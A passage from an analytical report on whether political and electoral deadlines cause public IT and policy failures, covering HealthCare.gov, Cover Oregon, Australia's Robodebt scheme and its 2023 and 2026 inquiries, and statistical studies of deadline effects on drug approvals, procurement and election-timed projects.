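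For the second enrolment period, CMS put quality ahead of delivering features on time. In April 2014 its managers spent three days deciding what the site needed most and cut about half of the requested additions. They decided to release new features only when they were ready, and set 7 October as the last day for changing code, except to fix faults found in testing. When a replacement login system fell behind, they adapted the old one and introduced the new one the following February. They also tried a new application form on a smaller group of customers in September before offering it to all new applicants.

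The site reopened on 15 November 2014, and CMS's systems had no outages. CMS had again worked to a fixed opening date, but this time it postponed unfinished features early enough to test the rest. However, one postponed feature was the automatic system for paying insurers, and auditors later found that the manual substitute lacked effective checks against payment errors.

### Poor leadership or the election?

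The HHS Office of Inspector General judged the lack of clear leadership the most critical fault. Below the head of CMS, no single official was responsible for the marketplace. When the inspectors asked who had led it, several staff named posts that nobody held, and between them they named four different divisions. The White House's chief information officer had recommended a single chief executive in late 2011. CMS gave the role to its chief operating officer in early 2013, in addition to that official's other duties and without a formal announcement. Seven people held one director's post during the five years the inspectors studied.

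Several facts support this judgement over the electoral explanation. Some CMS staff knew by late 2011 that the work was behind, and CGI began warning about late requirements in February 2012, well before the pause in rules. The login system was the first part to fail on launch day. Its builder, QSSI, had wrongly believed that visitors could look at plans without an account. Better communication would have prevented that mistake, which had nothing to do with the missing insurance rules. After the launch, a better-coordinated repair team did in two months what the earlier managers had failed to do in two years, although it also had outside experts, more money and a live system in which to find faults.

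But the inspectors did not compare leadership with the election as causes. They reviewed only HHS, CMS and the contractors, not the White House's reasons for delaying rules. They also found that HHS and CMS had spent too long on policy and left too little time to build the site, which is the problem a pause in rule-making would cause. One CMS manager told them, "The White House was in charge." Without a strong project leader, it may have been harder to warn the White House how its delays would affect the project.

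Politics also harmed the project in ways that had little to do with the election date. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to cost HHS $5 billion to $10 billion to carry out over ten years. Congress provided $1 billion, and HHS passed over half of it to other departments. In 2011, according to the Daily Herald, White House staff stopped CMS from publishing diagrams of how the federal exchange would work, fearing that Republicans would mock the diagrams. They also kept the contract specifications from mentioning the growing number of states likely to use the exchange. Opponents could have made such attacks on the law in any year.

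The pause lasted about eleven weeks, roughly a tenth of the two years CGI had for the work. Rules that were ready in June or July were delayed by closer to a fifth of that time. Eleven more weeks at the end of the schedule would have allowed about half the testing that experts recommended, but only if CMS had used them for testing and stopped changing its requirements, which seems unlikely given its record in 2013. The pause probably made the rush worse, but under the same management the site would probably have launched badly without it. Richard Foster, Medicare's former chief actuary, was harsher, calling the delays "a singularly bad decision" made for short-term political gain.

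### Cover Oregon

Oregon built its own exchange, Cover Oregon, and hired the software company Oracle to develop it. The website failed an end-to-end test three days before it was due to open in October 2013 and never opened fully to the public. The state hired 382 temporary staff to process applications on paper. On 25 April 2014 Cover Oregon's board voted unanimously to abandon Oracle's system and use HealthCare.gov, which was working by then. Governor John Kitzhaber, a Democrat, was seeking re-election that November, and people dispute whether his campaign influenced the decision to abandon the system.

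Willamette Week's *Kitzhaber's Secret Weapon* published emails showing that Patricia McCaig, Kitzhaber's campaign adviser, had played a leading role in the state's response from February 2014. She admitted to knowing little about the subject. On 9 April, 16 days before the board voted, she sent Kitzhaber a memo headed "managing/staging the decision", which set out steps ending with the board accepting the federal exchange. The campaign's polls showed that voters blamed the governor. McCaig also pressed for a lawsuit against Oracle and drafted Kitzhaber's letter asking the state's attorney general to sue. "We need to show the taxpayers that we are going after the money," she wrote in May.

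Oracle alleged in court that it had delivered a fully working website in February 2014 and that politics had driven the decision to switch. Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee took a similar view in May 2016. On the same day, the committee's Democratic staff blamed Oracle in *Oracle Was Primary Cause of Oregon's Failed Health Insurance Exchange Website* (2016). The report argued that switching was cheaper and less risky than repairing the site, and that every witness the committee interviewed had rejected the political explanation. McCaig had also denied that politics drove the decision.

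The witnesses' agreement is weak evidence because all five had worked for Oregon or Kitzhaber, one of them was McCaig, and the committee interviewed nobody from Oracle. The technical evidence is more persuasive. Bruce Goldberg, Cover Oregon's interim director, testified that in late February people could enrol only about half the time. Alex Pettit, its interim chief information officer, agreed that the 700 to 800 errors of the most serious kind then in the system were not normal for a public release. Oracle employees had privately called their work "so screwed up" that they could not understand how anyone had designed it that way.

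McCaig evidently managed the decision with the election in mind, but the site was also bad enough to justify abandoning it. The lawsuit looks more like the blame-shifting that Weaver described, although Oregon had a real grievance against Oracle. Kitzhaber won the election and resigned three months later amid investigations into alleged influence-peddling. Oregon and Oracle settled their lawsuits in September 2016, in a deal the state valued at about $100 million, so no trial decided which side was right.

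## Robodebt, 2014 to 2026

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare benefits that the government believed it had overpaid. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services, whose Centrelink offices paid benefits, compared the earnings people had declared with those their employers had reported to the tax office. When the figures differed, the department often calculated a debt by a method that could not show whether the person owed anything. In 2020 the government announced that it would refund the money it had collected and cancel the unpaid debts. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

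Robodebt's software followed fixed rules and used no trained model. Four days before the federal election of 2 July 2016, the governing Coalition promised to extend the scheme as part of about A$2 billion in welfare savings. Ministers had approved the scheme more than a year earlier, so the campaign cannot have led to the choice of method.

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, investigated Robodebt and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview of what happened.

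### Income averaging and the burden of proof

Australian law bases each benefit payment on what a person earned in that fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. The tax office's records instead contained a total for the period someone had worked, which the employer could report as the whole financial year. Robodebt divided this total equally among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

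Suppose a person works for the first 13 fortnights of the year and earns A$26,000, or A$2,000 a fortnight. The person then loses the job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully declares no income. If the employer gives the whole year as the period of work, averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. Under a simplified rule that withdraws 50 cents of benefit for every dollar earned above A$100, this reduces the benefit by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight. The calculation therefore shows a debt of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 for the fortnights on benefit, although the person owes nothing. A 10% penalty, which the department called a recovery fee, would raise the demand to A$6,435.

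If the employer had given the exact dates, the software would have assigned no income to the fortnights on benefit and calculated no debt. Averaging also works when someone earns the same amount every fortnight. But many people who claim benefits have casual or intermittent work, so the method was most often used on people for whom it was least reliable.

For years before Robodebt, the department compared its records with the tax office's, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the claimant and, if questions remained, required the employer to supply more exact pay details. Officers sometimes used averaging, often after the claimant had agreed that it matched their real income.

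Under Robodebt, the department accepted the employer's figure unless the claimant disproved it. The department sent people a letter telling them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply, it averaged their income. It also averaged the income of many who replied honestly, because they confirmed a correct annual total without being warned that the department would spread it over the year. Some former claimants never saw the letter, because it went to an old address or an online account they no longer checked.

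To disprove a debt, people might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, others were unhelpful, and some people did not want a former employer to know they had been on benefits. The Royal Commission also found that the staff who set up the system had deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. They wanted people to reply online because the expected savings depended on using few staff.

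### The 2015 budget proposal

The Coalition won office in September 2013 on a manifesto that listed budget control and debt reduction as its second priority. In July 2014 the social services minister, Kevin Andrews, proposed a strategy for recovering debts that the public owed to the government. Officials at Human Services then devised what became Robodebt.

They needed support from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law. In late 2014 that department's lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and its policy staff advised that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The method was a fixed rule, so the lawyers could identify its main fault without testing it, months before Cabinet considered the scheme.

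On 12 February 2015 Human Services sent a briefing, called an executive minute, to the new social services minister, Scott Morrison, who had recently spoken of being a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The minute recorded the Department of Social Services' view that the law would have to change. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes.

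By 3 March the draft for Cabinet no longer mentioned legal risk and stated that the scheme needed no legislation. It also left out averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a later investigation by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, traced this to Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services. On 27 February Withnell had told two Social Services officials that the revised scheme would not use averaging, and he had then deleted the references to it.

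Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the scheme on 25 March, less than six weeks after the executive minute. The deadline came from the annual budget, and the election was still 15 months away. In the weeks before a budget, the committee met for four to six hours at a time while Parliament was sitting. Morrison's portfolio alone had 51 proposals before the committee. The National Anti-Corruption Commission listed a "rushed and unrealistic timetable" among the main reasons for Withnell's conduct.

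The government announced the scheme in May as part of a package against welfare fraud and overpayment. Don Arthur of the Parliamentary Library reported that the package would cost Human Services A$204.9 million over five years and that the government expected net savings of A$1.5 billion over four. Most of the savings were to come from checking 866,857 discrepancies from the financial years 2010-11 to 2012-13. The planners had apparently assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant a similar number of debts. But officers had already reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files for each of those years, and the Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably recovered most of the money.

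### Pilots without an evaluation

In 2015 the department ran a pilot and then a manual version, in which staff did what software would later do. Only about 40% of the people it wrote to made contact. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes the inquiry's conclusion that, based on this result, about 60% of the planned reviews at full scale would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they would depend on averaging. That meant about 520,000 such debts from the original 866,857 discrepancies.

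Nobody properly evaluated the pilot or the manual version before the online system opened. The government had already extended the scheme in December 2015 to cover 2013-14 and 2014-15. During 2016 senior managers pressed staff for results and told the minister about record numbers of reviews, but not about the problems staff had reported.

### The savings pledge of June 2016

On 28 June 2016 the Coalition announced further welfare savings. Morrison, by then Treasurer, and the finance minister, Mathias Cormann, presented the party's final election costings and said they had "saved more than we have spent in this campaign". A Brisbane Times report, quoted in the TJRyan Foundation's *Federal election 2016*, put the welfare crackdown at A$2.3 billion and the net improvement to the budget at A$1.1 billion over four years. On those figures, the Coalition's other promises would have worsened the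 budget by about A$1.2 billion.

The Prime Minister asked for official costings on the day of the announcement, and officials finished them on 30 June, two days before the vote. They appear in the Parliamentary Budget Office's *Post-election report of election commitments*. Four of the five welfare items dealt with checking claimants' finances or collecting debts:

| Part of the pledge | Planned change | Net saving, 2016-17 to 2019-20 |
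|---|---|---:|
| Employment income | Extend Robodebt to 2015-16, 2016-17 and 2017-18, covering an expected 924,000 discrepancies | A$661.6 million |
| Other income | Make 750,000 more checks for 2014-15 to 2017-18 and deal with 125,000 discrepancies left from 2013-14 | A$526.6 million |
| Assets and investments | Make 490,151 more checks, using an expanded version of the online system | A$526.7 million |
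| Tax refunds | Take refunds from all current and former claimants with debts, including those already repaying | A$48.5 million |

These items add up to A$1.76 billion. The fifth concerned enforcing claimants' obligations. Only the employment-income item directly extended the original Robodebt measure, and it made up less than a third of the A$2.3 billion. The items on other income and on assets extended the wider compliance programme, and the change to tax refunds would have made debts easier to collect.

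Officials had estimated the employment-income savings by multiplying the number of people they expected to check by the share likely to owe money and by the average debt. They took the last two figures from earlier checks. The Parliamentary Budget Office rated the estimate as having low reliability, partly because the new checks might differ from the old ones. They differed a great deal, because in the old checks officers had concentrated on the most suspicious files and looked for evidence before raising a debt. The rating appeared in a report published after the election.

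The costing also described the online system as "developed and implemented", but the department did not begin its first limited release until July, after the costing was complete.

### The online launch and the first complaints

The department fully opened the online system in September 2016. The final trial had covered about 1,000 people, but the department was now sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), the department expected to make about 783,000 assessments in the 2016-17 financial year.

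The Royal Commission blamed haste for several of the technical faults. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared earlier. When it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it could count the same earnings twice. It also treated some allowances wrongly, and at times it stopped working altogether. Nobody had tested the screens with claimants, because the department had planned to do that in 2017.

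By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online process. Some had probably been overpaid, but averaging could not show which. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, part of a Senate committee's report, gave the number of people affected from November 2016 to March 2017 as 200,000 or more.

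News reports in December and January described families who received demands at Christmas and people who first heard of a debt from a collector. One described a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, in December, explaining that averaging was producing wrong debts and objecting to the penalty. On 10 January Tudge learned that a Centrelink worker had told a journalist about errors in the system. Less than 15 minutes later he had dictated a reply for the journalist that did not address the incorrect debts, according to the extracts published by Self Employed Australia.

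The department paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Officials misled the Ombudsman, who accepted in April that the system complied with the law. The system then resumed, and averaging continued.

### How the scheme ended

Engineers repaired HealthCare.gov within two months of its launch. Robodebt's errors became public about three months after its full launch, but the government kept using the method for almost three more years. Each false debt was a separate dispute, so the department could correct one person's debt without changing anything for the others.

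When people appealed, several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department did not appeal these decisions, but it kept using averaging. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that the method was not permissible. Nobody asked for a final version or acted on the draft.

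Two claimants took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also asked for an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady amount. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. It then settled the second case and accepted a court declaration against the method. A class action settlement followed in November 2020.

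By then it was clear that the scheme would never produce the expected savings. Officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

### What the 2016 campaign changed

The election campaign did not produce the unlawful method, and there is no good evidence that the election set the launch date. The first online release came in the same month as the vote, but the full launch was two months later. Letters demanding repayment would have been unlikely to win votes, so a minister worried about blame might have preferred to send them after the election, although no evidence shows that anyone delayed them for that reason.

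The pledge made the planned scheme much larger. It added three financial years to the five already covered, and the 924,000 discrepancies it covered outnumbered those in the original proposal. But the government had also extended the scheme in December 2015, outside an election campaign, so it might well have added those years in a later budget. The pledge's effect on the number of false debts is less certain than its effect on the plan, because the government abandoned averaging in 2019.

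The campaign may have done more harm by making the scheme harder to stop. The government included the scheme's additional years in its mid-year budget update of December 2016, when reports of false debts filled the news. Abandoning averaging in January would have meant giving up savings that the Coalition had just used to support its election promises. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, ministers attacked critics in the media and insisted that nothing had changed. The pledge gave them another reason to defend the scheme, but earlier budgets also depended on it, so they would have been reluctant to stop it anyway.

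The general search for savings explains more than the election campaign does. The extracts published by Self Employed Australia include a finding that officials worked under intense pressure amid a "powerful drive for savings". They judged success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. This pressure existed before the campaign and affected the original design, because the savings required a system that checked hundreds of thousands of people with few staff.

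Electoral politics may have made the savings drive more attractive without setting a deadline for it. The Coalition campaigned on budget control in 2013, and Tony Abbott said in December 2012 that he wanted to tell public servants how to carry out his policies from "day one". In the preface to the Royal Commission's report, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called hostility to welfare claimants "easy populism, useful for campaign purposes", and added that both sides of politics used it.

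More time would have helped with some of the faults. Testing could have exposed the deleted income and the duplicated earnings, and a proper evaluation of the pilot would have shown how often people failed to reply. But the department already had a clear legal warning in 2014, and extra months would have prevented the false debts only if somebody had been willing to act on that warning.

### The Royal Commission's findings on ministers

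The Labor government that took office in May 2022 set up the Royal Commission. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese noted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that Labor had promised the inquiry before the election. Labor stood to gain from an inquiry into its opponents, but the commission based its conclusions on a large documentary record, including more than 10,000 exhibits.

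Holmes criticised the rushed implementation and the lengths to which officials had gone to please ministers who wanted savings. The commission concluded that Morrison, as minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. The executive minute had told him that the scheme needed new legislation, but the Cabinet proposal stated the opposite without explanation, and he should have asked why. The commission also rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that he had been told averaging of this kind was an established practice. Bill Shorten, the Labor minister for government services, read out that finding at a press conference (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

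The commission found that Tudge knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debts. It also accused him of using the media to discourage criticism, the Goulburn Post reported. It said Christian Porter, who was social services minister when the complaints began, should at least have asked the department for any legal advice it held. Shorten also quoted the finding that Stuart Robert, a later minister responsible for the scheme, had publicly defended the debts with statistics that "he knew could not be right".

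### The 2026 corruption findings

In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred Morrison and five current or former officials to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, the anti-corruption commission's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, an independent former judge, reconsidered the decision. A deputy commissioner then led an investigation from April 2025, without the head's involvement. The anti-corruption commission examined the six and 33 other witnesses in private.

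The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its report on 11 March 2026 and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had deliberately misled the Department of Social Services about averaging in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at that department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission did not refer either official to prosecutors, because a court could not use their key admissions and the remaining evidence was too weak for a criminal case. It cleared Morrison and three officials, Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, of corrupt conduct.

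The government released the sealed chapter the next day. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reported that the Attorney-General had told Parliament that every investigation arising from the Royal Commission was complete. Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

The two inquiries disagree most sharply about what Morrison should have noticed. The Royal Commission relied on the Cabinet Handbook, which makes ministers responsible for the accuracy of the proposals they present. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that departments often changed their views while developing a proposal, and that ministers took the final version as assurance that officials had settled any differences. Morrison was not a lawyer and had dozens of proposals to consider. Finance officials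 also knew how the scheme would produce its savings and had not objected.

The Royal Commission and the later investigation also differ about what Morrison would have learned by asking. The Royal Commission thought Wilson would have replied that Human Services had dropped averaging. The later investigation found that two other Social Services officials had learned by 25 March that averaging remained and had come to accept it as lawful. They would probably have reassured Morrison. But the Royal Commission had found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have thought the scheme no longer needed new legislation.

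The anti-corruption investigation accepted Morrison's denial that he had asked officials to avoid new legislation, noting that officials who gave evidence to it supported the denial. The Royal Commission had taken a different view. The investigation's account of how ministers handled budget papers is plausible, but much of it came from Morrison. If that account is correct, the budget timetable weakened ministers' scrutiny as well as officials' preparation, because ministers had too little time to compare a proposal with the papers they had signed a few weeks before.

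The inquiries also disagree about past practice, though less than Morrison suggested. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison argued that the new report showed the disputed evidence was not untrue. The investigators found that compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort, after looking for better information. But the Royal Commission had rejected evidence that Morrison was told about this practice before the Cabinet committee met, and the investigators expressly declined to decide whether he was.

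The Royal Commission had also found that Campbell, who headed Human Services, was knowingly involved in misleading the Cabinet committee, that Halbert had helped to mislead the Ombudsman, and that Musolino, the department's chief lawyer, had dishonestly withheld legal advice. The later investigation concluded that none of the three had acted corruptly. It placed more blame on Malisa Golightly, another senior Human Services official, for putting unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver the scheme by unrealistic deadlines.

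The two inquiries disagreed partly because the Royal Commission examined whether ministers and officials had done their jobs properly, while the anti-corruption body had to decide whether six people had been corrupt. The anti-corruption body agreed with many of the earlier criticisms but stressed that serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption. Clearing Morrison of dishonesty therefore did not remove his formal responsibility, as minister, for what the department had put before Cabinet.

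The investigators concluded that independent legal advice before the committee's decision would very likely have prevented approval unless Parliament changed the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the question. It had also recommended that departments record the assumptions behind the savings they expected from welfare checks. The Prime Minister's department told the investigators that the government had put these recommendations into effect by February 2026.

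## Do deadlines cause the failures? Statistical studies and rival explanations

Investigators examined the NHS programme, HealthCare.gov, Cover Oregon and Robodebt because these projects went wrong. A list of such failures cannot show whether politically chosen dates cause failure, because it leaves out the projects that met such dates and worked.

Suppose a government runs 200 computer projects, ministers set the launch date for 120 of them, and 30% fail whoever sets the date. Then 36 projects with a minister's date fail, and so do 24 of the others. The dates made no difference, but someone who studies only those 60 failures will find that ministers set the date in 60% of them, and may conclude that the dates were to blame. To see the mistake, they would also have to look at the 140 successes, where ministers set the date in 60% of cases too.

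Jennings and Lodge considered examining every policy of a government over a fixed period, but judged this impractical because disasters are rare and each takes much work to explain. They collected known blunders instead. Such a collection can still rule out some explanations. For example, if some projects fail without a political deadline, a deadline is not necessary for failure. A fixed date does not guarantee failure either, since HealthCare.gov reopened on schedule in its second year without an outage. Judgments of failure can also change over time. Jennings and Lodge note that Peter Hall's book *Great Planning Disasters* opens with the Sydney Opera House, which Hall acknowledged had ultimately been a triumph.

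A better test compares many decisions, some made close to a deadline and some not, and measures their results the same way. Researchers have done this for medicines and government purchases, though most of the deadlines they studied were not electoral.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. Until 1992 it had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. A law passed that year let it charge companies fees in return for faster reviews. The limit was six months for the most important drugs and twelve months for the rest. Congress cut the twelve-month limit to ten months in 1997.

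In March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Zucker and Avorn, published a study that found later safety problems in 14% of drugs approved near these limits and 3% of drugs approved at other times. The FDA replied that their data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five "black box" warnings, which alert doctors to severe risks, but said the FDA's own records had missed others. The revised figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. This made near-deadline drugs about three times as likely to have severe problems, down from almost five times in the original study. The revised percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful could change the result considerably.

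*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) re-examined the question with more data. It first checked whether the limits had changed the FDA's behaviour, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, the approval rate among important drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. Before 1992 there was no such peak. When Congress shortened the limit for ordinary drugs from twelve months to ten, the peak for those drugs moved too, which is strong evidence that the limits affected the timing of decisions.

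Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before the limit had 3.27 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) Both estimates are very uncertain, with standard errors that imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 9 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The researchers suggest that work suffered in the final stage of review, when officials settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks.

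A difficult application might keep reviewers busy until the deadline and also involve a riskier drug. The researchers tried to control for this by including the disease, the number of earlier treatments for it, the drug's priority and the company's experience. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the researchers had still omitted obvious factors and that their data again contained clear errors. They found that with corrected data and additional factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had responded to the 2008 study, so both sides were defending earlier positions. The size of the effect remains disputed.

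*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* offers some support from other countries. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, even without formal targets. Drugs approved in these periods are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The paper attributes this pattern to regulators trying to finish pending work, so pressures other than a politician's deadline can also hurry officials.

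### IT projects begun at the end of the budget year

American federal agencies lose most of their unspent annual money if they do not commit it by 30 September. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the budget year as in an average week. IT projects begun in that last week received worse ratings.

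The ratings came from a public government website that scored major projects from 0 to 10, based on their cost and schedule performance and on how risky the agency's chief information officer judged them to be. The 2013 working paper covered 686 projects worth $130 billion. Projects begun in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower score, depending on which other factors Liebman and Mahoney controlled for. The published article put the increase at 2.3 times or more, according to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017).

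A few very large projects account for much of the difference. Of the money committed in the last week, 48.7% went to projects scoring below 4 out of 10, compared with 8.6% for the rest of the year. If every project counts equally, the shares are 10.6% and 5.7%. The smaller gap is still statistically significant in the main analysis, but only about ten last-week projects scored below 4.

The worse scores also came entirely from the chief information officers' judgements. Cost and schedule scores did not differ significantly, but they are unreliable because agencies could reset their targets after missing them. Officers might have marked projects down because they remembered the year-end rush. Liebman and Mahoney tested this by separating officers with more than three years at the agency from newer ones, and found similar results for both groups. Their sample excluded completed and cancelled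 projects, which they thought probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

Agencies might produce the same pattern by saving their least valuable projects for September, even if nobody rushed the work. Some evidence points to haste. Across federal purchasing, the share of competitive contracts with only one bidder rose by 1.7 percentage points, from about 20%, in the last week of the fiscal year. The Department of Justice, which may carry unspent IT money into later years, showed no year-end fall in quality, but it is only one agency with few contracts. Liebman and Mahoney could not say how much of the effect came from haste and how much from low-priority spending.

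The budget year ends every September, whether or not there is an election that autumn. The year-end deadline also rushes the planning and buying of a system, whereas a fixed launch date mainly shortens testing. The year-end rush is therefore more like the NHS programme's hurried contracts.

### Studies of elections

*Beware the Rush to Presumption, Part C* (Conover and Ellig, 2012) examines eight major rules that federal agencies issued in 2010 under the Affordable Care Act. One required insurers to let children stay on their parents' plans until age 26, and another limited insurers' power to exclude existing illnesses. The law set start dates for the provisions three, six or nine months after it passed in March 2010, and the agencies put the rules into effect without first publishing a proposal for comment. Conover and Ellig argue that Congress and the White House wanted people to see the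 law's benefits before the 2010 and 2012 elections.

Agencies have to publish an analysis of the costs and benefits of major rules. Conover and Ellig scored these analyses out of 60 for openness, quality and use in the decision. The best analysis of the 2010 health rules scored 25, while the best analyses of federal rules scored 43 in 2008 and 48 in 2009. None of the health analyses put a monetary value on the benefits, and most underestimated the costs. The analysis of a subsidy for early retirees' insurance exaggerated how many people would gain, because it ignored the employers who would have kept insuring them anyway.

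The scores measure the quality of each rule's analysis, and a rule with a poor analysis may still work well. Conover and Ellig scored the analyses themselves, using a scale from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre that published their paper. Their own comparison also weakens the electoral explanation, because the Bush administration's security rules after the attacks of September 2001 had similarly poor analyses. Those rules were also presidential priorities with short deadlines, so urgency may lower quality whether or not it comes from an election. The evidence on timing is more useful. The Obama administration issued popular health rules quickly before the 2010 vote and delayed more contentious ones until after the 2012 vote, which fits the theory that politicians seek credit and avoid blame.

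A rule meant to prevent electoral abuse can lead officials to rush to sign contracts before it takes effect. Colombia forbids most public bodies to award contracts without competition in the four months before a presidential election. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) compared the four presidential election years from 2014 to 2026 with ten other years. In the two weeks before the ban, officials signed 209% more of these contracts than in non-election years. During the ban, the number fell by 95%. The increase over the eight weeks before the ban was only 29%, which could be chance, so the rush was brief.

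The two researchers cite an earlier study that found no effect from the ban, and explain that its method removed the kind of change they measured. Their data cover when officials signed contracts, not whether suppliers did the work badly. They also cannot be sure that the ban reduced the total number of contracts, because officials may have signed some of them earlier.

Marx (2017), in *Elections as Incentives*, studied World Bank-funded development projects that African governments carried out between 1995 and 2014. Governments finished projects faster as an election approached, but only in sectors where voters could easily see the results: roads, electricity, water, schools and health. In these sectors, each additional year before the next election reduced the completion rate by 13%. Elections had no measurable effect on projects in agriculture, industry, finance or administration.

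Marx also estimated that finishing a visible project shortly before an election raised the governing party's or leader's local vote share by about 13 percentage points, while finishing other projects made no clear difference. To test whether finishing the projects caused the gain, Marx used the workloads of the World Bank staff who supervised them, because an overworked supervisor could delay completion for reasons unrelated to local politics. If the same pattern holds for computer systems, governments facing an election are likely to rush a health-insurance website more than a fraud-detection system that few voters see.

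Other research has found no electoral cycle in World Bank projects, so the result needs confirmation. Marx also counted a project as complete if it had ended and the World Bank had paid out at least 90% of the promised money. This definition doesn't measure the quality of the work, so a clinic with a leaking roof could count as complete.

Marx and the Colombian researchers provide evidence about when governments act, while the drug and federal IT studies provide evidence about quality near other kinds of deadlines. Public systems launched just before elections plausibly have more faults, but that conclusion requires combining results from quite different settings.

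### The case for other causes

Large computer projects disappoint so often that elections may explain little of the problem. Douglas (2021), in *An insider's perspective*, cites industry research indicating that almost all large software projects fall short of their original expectations, including those at private companies, which do not face elections. Douglas interviewed 75 people involved in large public projects in Australia and New Zealand and concluded that governments kept using methods that did not work, leaders failed to cooperate, and people forgot the lessons of one project before starting the next. A few projects succeeded because unusually capable people worked around the official procedures.

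Size creates difficulties that have nothing to do with politics. Five systems can have up to 10 connections between pairs, while 20 systems can have up to 190, and testers may need to check each one. Larger projects also require more organisations to agree on what they want. Douglas's interviewees mostly favoured replacing large projects with a series of smaller ones.

Governments often lack the staff to manage such work. Jennings and Lodge note that writers often blame cost overruns in large IT projects on civil servants' lack of expertise in buying systems, and that constant reorganisation destroys departments' memory of earlier mistakes. Contracts can also cause problems, especially if they commit a government for many years or divide responsibility among bodies that do not know one another's aims. Poor leadership can make these problems worse, as the health department's inspector general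 concluded about HealthCare.gov.

Some failures blamed on deadlines may be due to bad estimates. Douglas describes the forecasts for large projects as guesses. If officials had already underestimated the time needed, as may have happened with the NHS programme, investigators may still blame the minister who shortened the schedule further, because that cut is easy to see.

These causes are well supported, but that does not mean deadlines are harmless. Douglas relied on insiders, who had reasons to blame the system they worked in. If almost every large project disappoints, the causes they share cannot explain why some fail much worse than others. Politicians may choose both a large project and an early date to have something impressive to show. A short schedule probably does the most damage to a weak team, since it leaves no time to hire specialists or replace a supplier. In that case the deadline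 and the weak team are both causes, and there is no sensible way to divide the blame between them.

### The case for deadlines

A project without a deadline can go on almost indefinitely, because departments keep asking for additions and further testing nearly always finds something else to fix. A fixed date forces managers to decide what they can do without, as HealthCare.gov's managers did in its second year.

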